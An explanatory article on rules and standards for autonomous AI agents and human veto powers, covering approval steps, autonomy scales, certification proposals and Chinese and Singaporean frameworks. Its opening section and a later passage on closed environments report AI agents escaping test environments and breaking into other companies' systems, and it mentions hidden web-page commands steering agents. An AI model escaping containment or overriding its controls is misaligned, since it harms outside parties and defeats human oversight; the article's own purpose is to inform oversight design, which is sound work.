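# Standards and regulation for autonomous AI agents and the human veto

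## What AI agents are and where a human veto fits

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools or devices. For example, an agent can book a flight, while a chatbot only answers questions about flights. Agents can also send messages, change files, run code and pay for goods, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Governments, companies and standards bodies (organisations such as ISO that agree and publish technical standards) are now writing rules on how much an agent may do alone. Many of these rules concern the veto, which is a person's power to prevent an agent's action from taking effect.

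The human veto became a pressing issue in 2025 and 2026, when agents that write code or operate a web browser became ordinary products and began to work for longer without supervision. A person can read and approve five actions in an afternoon but would struggle to review five hundred. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents, as the International Bar Association reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These incidents all happened during the companies' own tests, so they are weak evidence about how often agents misbehave in an ordinary office, but they do show that an agent can go well beyond its instructions.

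### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's instructions are also text, and describe the job, whom the agent works for and what it must leave alone. The agent's tools are other programs it can call, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. Its memory is whatever it keeps from one step or job to the next, often just a file of notes that goes back into the model's input. Its permissions determine which tools it can actually use, on whose accounts, and up to what amount.

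An ordinary program, which engineers call scaffolding, connects these parts. The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs, and the scaffolding either runs the tool or doesn't, so the model never accesses a bank account directly. A person can intervene after the model produces the text and before the scaffolding runs the tool.

Two safeguards that look alike can differ greatly in strength. "Ask before you pay" is an instruction, and a good model will usually follow it. But the model may misread it, or may come across a web page with instructions to do the opposite. If the payment tool itself will not run until a person has clicked yes, neither failure can cause an unapproved payment, provided the agent has no other way to pay.

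The US government describes agents in much the same way. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. The agencies add that a system may contain several sub-agents, with software to coordinate them. That complicates a veto, since stopping one sub-agent does not necessarily stop the others.

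"Super intelligence" in that title means AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order defines SI as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so even a simple program that recommends products counts. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, as Stanciuc noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using the old term.

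NIST has followed the order and renamed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's page on the centre, sets out its duties under the new name but does not explain the change. On 14 May 2026, the day of a NIST workshop on the subject, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented slides titled *AI Incident Management*; by November, NIST was calling the same event the *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The AI Risk Management Framework, probably the agency's best-known work on AI, still has its old name on NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency last edited the day after the order. Anyone searching NIST's documents should therefore try both the old and new terms.

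### One task, from goal to action

Suppose the manager of a dental practice types: "We're low on gloves. Order enough for a month and spend no more than €300."

The scaffolding sends this sentence to the model, along with the standing instructions, notes from memory (the practice buys medium nitrile gloves) and a list of the available tools: a stock spreadsheet, two suppliers' web shops, a payment card and email. The model first outputs a request to open the spreadsheet. The scaffolding opens it and adds its contents to the model's input. According to the spreadsheet, the practice uses 40 boxes a month and has six left.

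Next the model writes a request for prices. One supplier has none in stock, and the other charges €7 a box. The model then writes an order for 34 boxes, totalling €238, and a call to the payment tool. The scaffolding checks that this shop is on the permitted list and that the sum is below the card's limit, and the payment goes through. The agent emails a confirmation to the manager, adds a line to its notes and stops.

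In every round, the model proposes a step, the scaffolding carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. This cycle is the "loop" in "human in the loop". The first two rounds here, which open the spreadsheet and fetch the prices, only read information. The order and the payment cost money and involve a third party, so a sensible manager would worry about them far more than about the spreadsheet.

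### Four points at which a person can intervene

**Setting limits beforehand.** Before the agent starts, the manager can put a €300 ceiling on the card, allow purchases from only two shops, and block access to patient records. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise operators to give an agent only the access its task needs, to state the bounds of the task clearly in its instructions, and where possible to let it connect only to addresses on an approved list. Such limits work even when nobody is supervising the agent. But a spending ceiling checks only the amount, so it would block an order for the right gloves at €301 while still allowing the agent to buy the wrong ones for less.

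**Approving an action.** The scaffolding can hold the order until the manager says yes. Rules and product manuals often call this pause an approval step. The protection it gives depends on what the manager sees and how carefully they read it. If the message reads "Pay €238?", the manager can't tell from it that the gloves are the wrong size.

**Stopping work in progress.** A stop button helps if the manager finds the agent filling the basket with aprons. But stopping the agent doesn't undo the steps it has already taken, and a half-finished task can be worse than one never started. For example, the practice may have paid for an order that has no delivery address. Engineers therefore try to bring a stopped system into a safe state, in which it does no further harm. The three agencies want operators to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. Either a person or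 software can trigger these controls, and the agencies also recommend automated enforcement.

**Reviewing or undoing it afterwards.** The next morning the manager reads the record of what the agent did, spots a mistake and returns the gloves. This is possible only if there is a record, and only for actions that can be reversed. A shop will usually take back unopened boxes, but the manager can't undo an email that a supplier has already read.

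These points are not interchangeable, and a set of rules can rely heavily on some of them and omit another. For example, the headings of the agencies' ten practices cover technical limits, monitoring, shutdown, keeping evidence and stronger containment before an agent resumes work, but none of the ten practices is about a person approving individual actions. This is likely because they are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision", and pausing at every step would defeat the purpose of such a test. That reason does not apply to a dental practice using an agent to buy gloves.

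### In the loop, on the loop, and the veto

A human is in the loop when an action waits until a person approves it, and on the loop when the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. The easiest way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the manager is at lunch, a practice with a human in the loop still has no gloves on order when the manager gets back. With a human on the loop, 34 boxes are already on the way, possibly of the wrong product. The first arrangement therefore tends to fail through delay, and the second through actions that nobody wanted.

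The same agent can work under both arrangements, needing approval for payments and only being watched for everything else. People also use the terms loosely. Some call any setup that includes a person "human in the loop", even if that person only has a dashboard to check among many other tasks. When a supplier uses the phrase, it is worth asking whether the agent waits for an answer and, if so, what it does in the meantime.

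A veto can fall on either side of this distinction. The simplest veto is refusing an action at an approval step. Pressing stop vetoes the steps that the agent has not yet taken, and a spending ceiling is a kind of standing veto over every larger payment. Returning the gloves is a remedy rather than a veto, because the purchase has already taken effect. A borderline case arises if the shop holds each order for an hour before it charges the card, and the manager can cancel within that hour. The agent has finished its part, but the action has not taken effect. The manager then has a veto window, which is a limited time in which a person can block an action that otherwise goes ahead. Silence counts as consent here, so the manager is closer to being on the loop than in it.

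A veto is useful whatever caused the agent's mistake, so it covers more cases than some official definitions of the problem. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight, and they include unauthorised payments as an example. They exclude actions caused by an attacker, for instance through commands hidden in a web page that the agent reads, because they treat those actions as instructed. That makes sense for investigators, who need to know whether to look for a fault in the agent or for an intruder. But the dental practice loses €238 in either case, and the same approval step could prevent the loss.

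### Kinds of rule and their force

If a rule requires a person to approve any payment above €300 that an agent makes, the consequences of ignoring it depend almost entirely on what kind of document the rule appears in.

A legal requirement for a human veto binds everyone the law covers. Anyone who breaks it can be fined or ordered to change the product or take it off the market, and in some cases people who were harmed can sue for damages. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, is the most prominent law with requirements for human oversight.

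A regulator, an authority that enforces a law, may instead put the sentence in guidance on how it interprets that law. Ignoring guidance is not normally an offence in itself, but it is risky because the regulator also decides whom to investigate. A business that doesn't follow the guidance will also have to show that it met the law by other means. Courts occasionally disagree with the regulator's interpretation.

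A requirement for a human veto may well look stricter in a voluntary standard than in the law, because standards bodies write "shall" for their requirements and a newcomer can easily mistake this for a legal command. Nobody has to adopt the standard, and nobody is fined for departing from it. But a business that claims to follow the standard can lose its certificate if it departs from it, and a business that has promised a customer to follow it would be in breach of contract. A court deciding whether a business was careless may also use a well-known standard as a measure of ordinary care.

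NIST is a government agency, but its work on agents belongs with the voluntary material rather than with regulators' guidance, because NIST does not enforce any AI law. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) commits the agency to producing voluntary guidelines that inform industry-led standards.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but a product that does so gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Suppose the sentence about payments were in such a standard, and a provider (the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market) chose a different safeguard. The provider would not have broken the law, but it would lose the presumption and have to prove with its own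 evidence that its safeguard was good enough. That can be slow and expensive, so providers have a strong reason to follow a harmonised standard even though it is voluntary.

Last, the sentence may be a company's own policy. An employee who ignores it may face discipline. If a provider has written it into its terms of use, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its own work) may lose access for breaking it. When the company breaks its own policy, often nothing happens, and the company can change the policy soon afterwards. But it can face legal consequences if it has advertised the policy to customers, because consumer-protection authorities can treat a broken public promise as deception, or if a law requires it to follow what it has published.

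## Scales of autonomy for AI agents

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale of how much an agent does without a person. Levels appeal to people who write rules because they can require more safeguards at higher levels. There are now many such scales for AI agents, and several borrow from two older scales, one for undersea vehicles and one for cars.

### Two older scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a remote operator can share control of an underwater vehicle with a computer. Their scale has ten levels, which in simplified form are:

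1. The person makes every decision, and the computer only carries it out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer also recommends an option, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer picks an action and does it if the person approves.
6. The computer picks an action, tells the person, and goes ahead unless the person stops it.
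7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. It reports only if the person asks.
9. It reports only if it decides that the person should know.
10. It also decides whether to do the job at all.

At level 5 the human is in the loop, and at level 6 the human has a window in which to veto the action. Sheridan and Verplank gave the person plenty of time to do so, while a well-known 2000 revision by Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens allows only a restricted time. A system is at level 6 whether the window lasts a day or two seconds. From level 7 upwards, the person hears of an action only afterwards, if at all.

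The 1978 scale measures who makes a decision, who carries it out and who learns of it. It is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels to ranges on the scale.

On a single ladder, any gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020) instead treats automation and control as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a lot of both. For example, an agent that orders gloves by itself, using a card with a low spending limit and a shop that accepts cancellations, is highly automated and still under close control. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that levels of automation predict how well people and machines perform together or help designers of highly automated systems.

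The scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. It classifies systems by who does the driving and who takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system also works only in certain conditions, but if nobody takes over it brings the car to a safe state, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder. A Level 5 system has no such limits and can drive on any road that an ordinary skilled driver could manage.

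Three features of J3016 matter for the agent scales that imitate it. First, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, because, in SAE International's view, no complete set of tests could establish the level. Under the scale, a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the one who must take over. Second, the levels are not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Third, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking.

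J3016 also allows a slower veto at higher levels of automation. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 must hand over control immediately when the user asks, but those at Levels 4 and 5 may delay. For example, a car in a tight convoy may leave it first, because a human driver might not be able to keep such small gaps safely.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a five-level scale specifically for AI agents and names each level after the user's remaining role. It illustrates every level with the same agent and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

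At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for small parts of it. For example, the agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine and offers a summary when the user opens a report. The agent acts only when the user requests or approves the action. Microsoft Copilot is one example of an L1 agent.

The L2 user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might summarise reports while the user analyses the data. The user can change anything the agent has produced and can take over its part at any time. The example given for L2 is OpenAI's browser agent, Operator.

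At L3 the agent does most of the planning and the work, and the user acts as a consultant. The agent asks which strands of the literature to pursue and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but may not be able to take over or edit the output directly. Google's Gemini Deep Research is an L3 agent.

An L4 agent contacts its user, now an approver, only if it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. It shows its plan but doesn't invite comments. For example, it might choose datasets itself, but ask the user for a key to an analysis tool and for approval of the final report's format. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. Devin, a coding agent, works at this level. Feng and colleagues warn that users of L4 agents may approve requests without reading them, and that the agent may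 fail to recognise which actions are consequential.

At L5 the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles itself. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control. The examples are research systems, including Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. All these placements date from June 2025, and the commercial products have changed since then.

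The names are easy to misread. An L4 "approver" sees only the requests that the agent brings up, and someone who has to approve every action is closer to L1. Another scale, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, uses two of the same words for the role of the AI. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places "AI as a consultant", which waits for a person to call on it, at level 2 of that scale and "AI as a collaborator" at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the collaborator at L2 and the consultant at L3.

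### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far the developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They distinguish this from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which depends largely on its tools. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback. Their research example supports this distinction, because the model, the tools and the computer stay the same from L1 to L5 and only the user's involvement changes.

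Other researchers define autonomy differently. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), it means how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without help, which is a measure of ability. A scale by Mirsky (2025) combines ability with design. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent reaches L3 on Mirsky's scale only if it can recognise that a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in that study sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but they appeared to be at L2 because they could not reliably recognise their limits and hand over. A developer can't move such an agent to L3 by changing a setting, because the agent lacks the required ability.

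The claim that autonomy is a design choice seems right when a developer wants to restrict an agent, because a capable agent can always be made to ask its user more often. A developer can just as easily make a weak agent ask less often, but then nobody will be there to catch its mistakes, unless its tasks are very simple. L3 and L4 also require the agent to judge well when to consult its user. The developer can avoid relying on that judgment by building fixed approval steps into the scaffolding, but only for actions that somebody has anticipated.

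*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a sensible way to combine the two ideas. An organisation first assesses what the agent can do, then uses that assessment to inform, but not determine, a separate decision about how much autonomy to allow it.

### Autonomy certificates

If autonomy is a choice, a developer could tell others what it has chosen, and someone independent could check. Feng and colleagues therefore propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, its prompts, its tools and the environment in which it works. The procedure would run as follows:

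1. The developer applies. It gives the certifying body a working agent, set up privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", which is a documented argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The certifying body runs its own private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the autonomy case describes.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise it tells the developer, who can submit a new version of the agent or of the case. The certifying body could be a government institute, a non-profit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company.
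4. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
5. A change to the agent's specifications or its environment can void the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a new tool that can alter a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer then has to apply again, although a minor update could go through faster.

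Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the pass mark on all of them, it counts as L5. If it fails, a person on standby approves or rejects its actions, as an L4 user would. If that is not enough, the person gives the kind of feedback expected at L3, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it passes with the least help.

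This test is seriously flawed because it partly measures ability. An agent that never consults anyone and fails half its tasks will pass only with a lot of human help, so the test will probably grade it L1 or L2, even though nothing in its design makes it wait for a person. An "L1" certificate would then give buyers false reassurance.

SAE International concluded that no complete set of tests could verify the level of an automated driving system, and there is little reason to think an agent with a browser and a terminal would be easier to test exhaustively than a car. It is better to test individual controls. For example, a tester can establish fairly quickly whether a payment tool stays blocked until someone clicks yes.

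Keeping certificates valid would also take a lot of work, since developers often change models and prompts, and customers make changes too. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, puts agents for businesses at levels 1 to 2 during design and levels 3 to 5 in use. A certificate that a developer obtained before its customers configured the product could easily show the wrong level.

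### One coding agent on four scales

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) presents the Cloud Security Alliance's draft scale, modelled on J3016, as a basis for discussion. Reavis is chief executive of the Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing security. At Level 0 the AI gives information and people take all the actions. At Level 1 a person approves every action. At Level 2 a person approves a whole plan and the agent carries it out. At Level 3 the agent acts alone within fixed boundaries, such as a spending limit of $1,000, and asks for guidance when it reaches them. At Level 4 people only monitor the agent and step in if something looks wrong. At Level 5 the agent can set its own goals.

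Reavis ties each level to duties inside the company. The owner of a business unit could authorise a Level 1 agent and review it once a year, while a Level 4 agent would need an executive to accept the risk in writing and might need a review every week. Reavis also insists that software enforce the boundaries, because a policy that restricts an agent to test systems is worthless if the agent has access to live ones.

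In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents on five levels by how much the model controls what the program does. On the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. On the second, the model chooses between two paths. On the third, it selects a tool and its inputs, and on the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop. On the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

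Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent plans the repair, edits some files, writes a small test program and runs it. In a cautious setting, it asks before every edit and every command. In a relaxed setting, it works freely inside the project folder, lists what it has done, and asks only before it installs software or publishes the code. The four scales for agents and automation would grade it roughly like this:

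| Scale | Cautious setting | Relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | 5 | 7 for most steps, 5 for installing and publishing |
| Feng and colleagues (L1 to L5) | Unclear: L1 for approvals, L3 or L4 for planning | L4 |
| Reavis (0 to 5) | 1 | 3 |
| Mitchell and colleagues (five levels) | Top level | Top level |

The change of setting moves the agent up two levels on Reavis's scale but doesn't change its level on the scale by Mitchell and colleagues, because the agent writes and runs new code either way. Their table lists the system as in control at the top level, which poorly describes an agent that can't run a single command until the developer agrees. But their scale reflects a danger that Reavis's Level 1 could hide. A developer who approves a command to run 300 lines of new code may have little idea what the code will do.

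The scale by Feng and colleagues has no obvious place for the cautious setting, in which the agent makes its own plans but waits for approval. An L1 agent also waits for approval, but it leaves the planning to the user. Feng and colleagues put GitHub's coding agent at L3 and Devin at L4.

The term "level 4 agent" in a contract or regulation is close to meaningless unless the document names the scale. An L4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale still asks before consequential actions, so it is roughly a Level 3 agent on Reavis's scale. Reavis's Level 4 has no routine approvals. A buyer would do better to ask a supplier which actions the agent takes without approval.

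### Several levels in one task, and different stakes

In its relaxed setting, the coding agent operates at two of Sheridan and Verplank's levels within a single task. SAE International avoids assigning several levels to one system by grading the feature in use instead of the whole car. But a driver changes features perhaps a few times in a journey, while an agent may switch between free and restricted actions every few seconds.

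Reavis leaves open whether a system should have one level or several. Reavis also suggests that the level could change with circumstances, so that an agent normally at Level 3 would drop to Level 1 during a security incident. A rule would probably be more useful if it set a level for each kind of action rather than for a whole product.

Published autonomy grades for whole products are approximate. The AI Agent Index puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. It is based on public information and, where possible, hands-on use of the agents' interfaces. It involved no experimental testing, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments.

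A bigger limitation is that a level doesn't show what is at stake. An agent that sorts holiday photos and an agent that runs a payroll could both be at L4. Reavis accepts that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and suggests a grid that sets controls for each combination of level and type of action. For payments, the grid could require approval of every transaction at Level 1, a limit on each batch at Level 2, and a maximum amount and a list of permitted sellers at Level 3. Reavis asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, and leaves the answer to each organisation.

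*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a second scale, for how far an agent's actions can reach. Reversibility belongs on this scale because it depends on the action, not on who authorised it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) likewise treats the levels of Feng and colleagues as one part of a wider risk rating. An autonomy level alone is not enough to base a rule on, and sorting individual actions by risk is a separate task.

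Agents at neighbouring levels can pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that earns money on its own and an L4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so. If the user simply clicks yes, the two are about equally risky.

### The argument over full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues use their scale to argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research and product marketing, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control.

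Mitchell and colleagues' most specific argument is about security. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers determine what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create breaches that the developers did not foresee, and might override the controls on it. Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

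Others agree, including *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025). *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes the milder position that fully autonomous agents are premature for complex real-world work. Reavis similarly considers Level 5 unsuitable for businesses because adequate controls do not exist yet. Better technology could answer both objections. Mitchell and colleagues go further and would want people to keep some control even over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

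Mitchell and colleagues discuss several arguments against their position. Some researchers think fully autonomous systems would help explain human intelligence, or would compensate for human error and irrationality. Others expect AGI to be fully autonomous by nature, and hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that AGI, if anyone builds it, should still be under some human control. That reply doesn't really answer the point about human error, since a person who can overrule a machine can also overrule it wrongly.

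Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. A person's involvement can make the result worse if the material is too complex for them to understand. Careful development may also be justified if the agent works in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. Developers would have to show that the environment is closed. The OpenAI models that entered another company's systems in 2026 had first escaped from a test environment.

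Mitchell and colleagues present weaker evidence than their conclusion needs. Their review identifies plausible ways for agents to cause harm, but it doesn't measure how often harm occurs or how much worse it gets from one level of autonomy to the next. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, yet their analysis suggests that assistance, efficiency and relevance may all improve as autonomy increases. The missile alarm is a good argument for human checks on decisions about war, but it has little bearing on an agent that tidies up code in a sealed test environment.

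Much of the dispute also comes from differing definitions of "fully autonomous". Reavis uses the term for an agent that sets its own goals, while Feng and colleagues use it for one that takes no input from its user but still has an off switch. Mitchell and colleagues include the words "beyond predefined constraints" in their definition. If those words were removed, a ban would cover any coding agent that runs the programs it writes, including ones that developers use every day. Keeping them would restrict the ban to agents that can get past their limits, and regulators would need to decide which limits count and how a developer could prove that they hold.

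## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An agent that stopped for approval before every step would save its user little time. Most rules therefore require approval only for certain actions, based on some mix of five tests: how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the action involves sensitive data, whether it affects outsiders, and whether it has legal effect.

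### Five tests for an action

How much harm an agent can cause depends on its job as well as the action it takes. A wrong figure is a nuisance in internal meeting notes but can cause a serious loss in a bank transfer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes a similar comparison. IMDA also wants organisations to consider how many business processes rely on the agent and how critical those processes are.

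Reversibility can be hard to judge. Some actions look easy to reverse but create obligations, as when an agent accepts an offer and so enters into a contract. Reversing an action also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. A company that keeps deleted files for 30 days can't restore a file that nobody misses until day 40.

The test for sensitive data also covers actions that change nothing. When an agent opens a patient's file, the contents enter the model's input, and a later step can leak them. The risk grows if the agent has a lasting memory, because it can carry the data into other jobs. A rule that requires approval only when an agent writes data would not guard against this risk.

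Outsiders, such as suppliers and job applicants, usually cannot stop an agent and may not know that one is involved. IMDA lists access to external systems twice as a risk factor. Such access makes a mistake more harmful, because the agent can leak data to another company or overload that company's systems. It also makes a mistake more likely, because a web page can contain hostile instructions.

An action has legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, as when an agent accepts terms of service or files a tax return. A spending limit can miss these actions because they may not involve an immediate payment. The EU AI Act's high-risk categories serve a similar purpose, but they classify whole systems by use rather than individual actions.

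The tests often give conflicting results. A $10 payment may be irreversible but trivial, while a $10,000 hotel booking with free cancellation is large but easy to undo. A rule therefore has to specify whether meeting one test is enough to require approval or whether somebody weighs them together. If one is enough, the agent will stop very often. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, so a sales agent that followed the list literally would need approval for every email.

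### China's three classes of decision

Three Chinese government bodies put out *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* on 8 May 2026: the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Xinhua's official summary, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), lists 19 uses the government wants to promote, in areas from scientific research to social governance. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gave unauthorised actions, privacy leaks and loss of control as reasons for the document.

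Item 6, in the full English translation published by the newsletter Geopolitechs, separates three classes of decision: those that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may take by itself. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. The agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

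In the third class, an agent may act without asking, but the user keeps the final say and must still be able to overrule it. This requires at least a record of what the agent did and some way to stop or undo it. Overruling a payment has little effect once the money has left the account, so irreversible actions fit badly into the third class, although item 6 does not exclude them.

Item 6 gives no examples and doesn't specify who should set the boundaries. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers or submit government forms, and the Opinions answer none of these questions. One developer could require authorisation for every bill an agent pays while another lets the agent pay bills freely, and both could plausibly claim to follow item 6.

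The Opinions mainly direct the work of government departments. They make the three issuing bodies responsible for implementation and contain no fines, and much of the text "encourages", "supports" or "explores". China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* cites Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, who describes the Opinions as a supporting document to the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025. That plan aims for over 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. Wang thinks the Opinions are meant for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platform companies, which need rules for trials and wider use. A private company that ignores item 6 would probably not break the law for that reason alone, but it must still obey China's existing laws, and the authorities can later turn the item into binding rules.

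Whether stricter duties apply depends on the sector. For "sensitive sectors and key industries", regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. The Opinions don't list these sectors, but a separate item supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so those four are the clearest candidates. Geopolitechs expects finance, energy, government services and the courts to face heavier duties too. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

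This approach sorts by sector, while item 6 sorts by decision, and the two can conflict. An agent that orders gloves for a clinic works in healthcare, but its riskiest action is a small purchase. An office agent works in a low-risk field but may be able to email all of the company's customers.

### What has followed in China

Much of the follow-up so far concerns how agents connect to each other and to devices. In June 2026, China published its first national standard on connecting agents, which provides for digital identities (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). In July, the China Internet Association released a voluntary pact on agents and personal information (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed in September, and China Daily's *Safety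 framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discusses what it means for agents. On 4 November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent issued a convention with eight measures covering areas such as security and user protection (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). The Opinions had encouraged this kind of self-regulation.

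The industry ministry's notice of 6 November has more force because it controls access to the market. It covers phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. Makers must test how the agent works with the device as part of the checks for a network access licence, and must report major changes afterwards, according to *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. According to 周's Xinhua report, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the ministry also wants closer management of permissions and of how agents carry out tasks. The notice also promotes a system in which app developers declare whether they allow agents to use their apps. This would give developers a kind of standing veto, since the developer of a banking app could refuse all agents, even those the phone's owner has authorised.

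China's Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability, under which a provider of software-based generative AI is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, however, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A provider that stops requiring the user's approval for a decision and lets the agent make it may therefore take on more legal risk, even though no rule specifies whether that decision needs approval.

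### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's framework gives companies more practical detail than the Opinions but has less legal force. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). It is voluntary, best-practice guidance (Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*). After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June.

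The framework has four dimensions:

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The organisation decides whether a job suits an agent at all, then limits the agent's tools and access.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. It assigns responsibilities and decides where a person must approve.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. It builds safeguards into the system, tests the agent and monitors it in use.
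4. Enable end-user responsibility. It tells users what the agent can do and trains those who oversee it.

Under the second dimension, IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare and law, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data. It also suggests two kinds of checkpoint that a fixed list of dangerous actions would miss. The first is for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The second is set by the user, who can ask to approve every purchase above $50 even if the company's own limit is $500.

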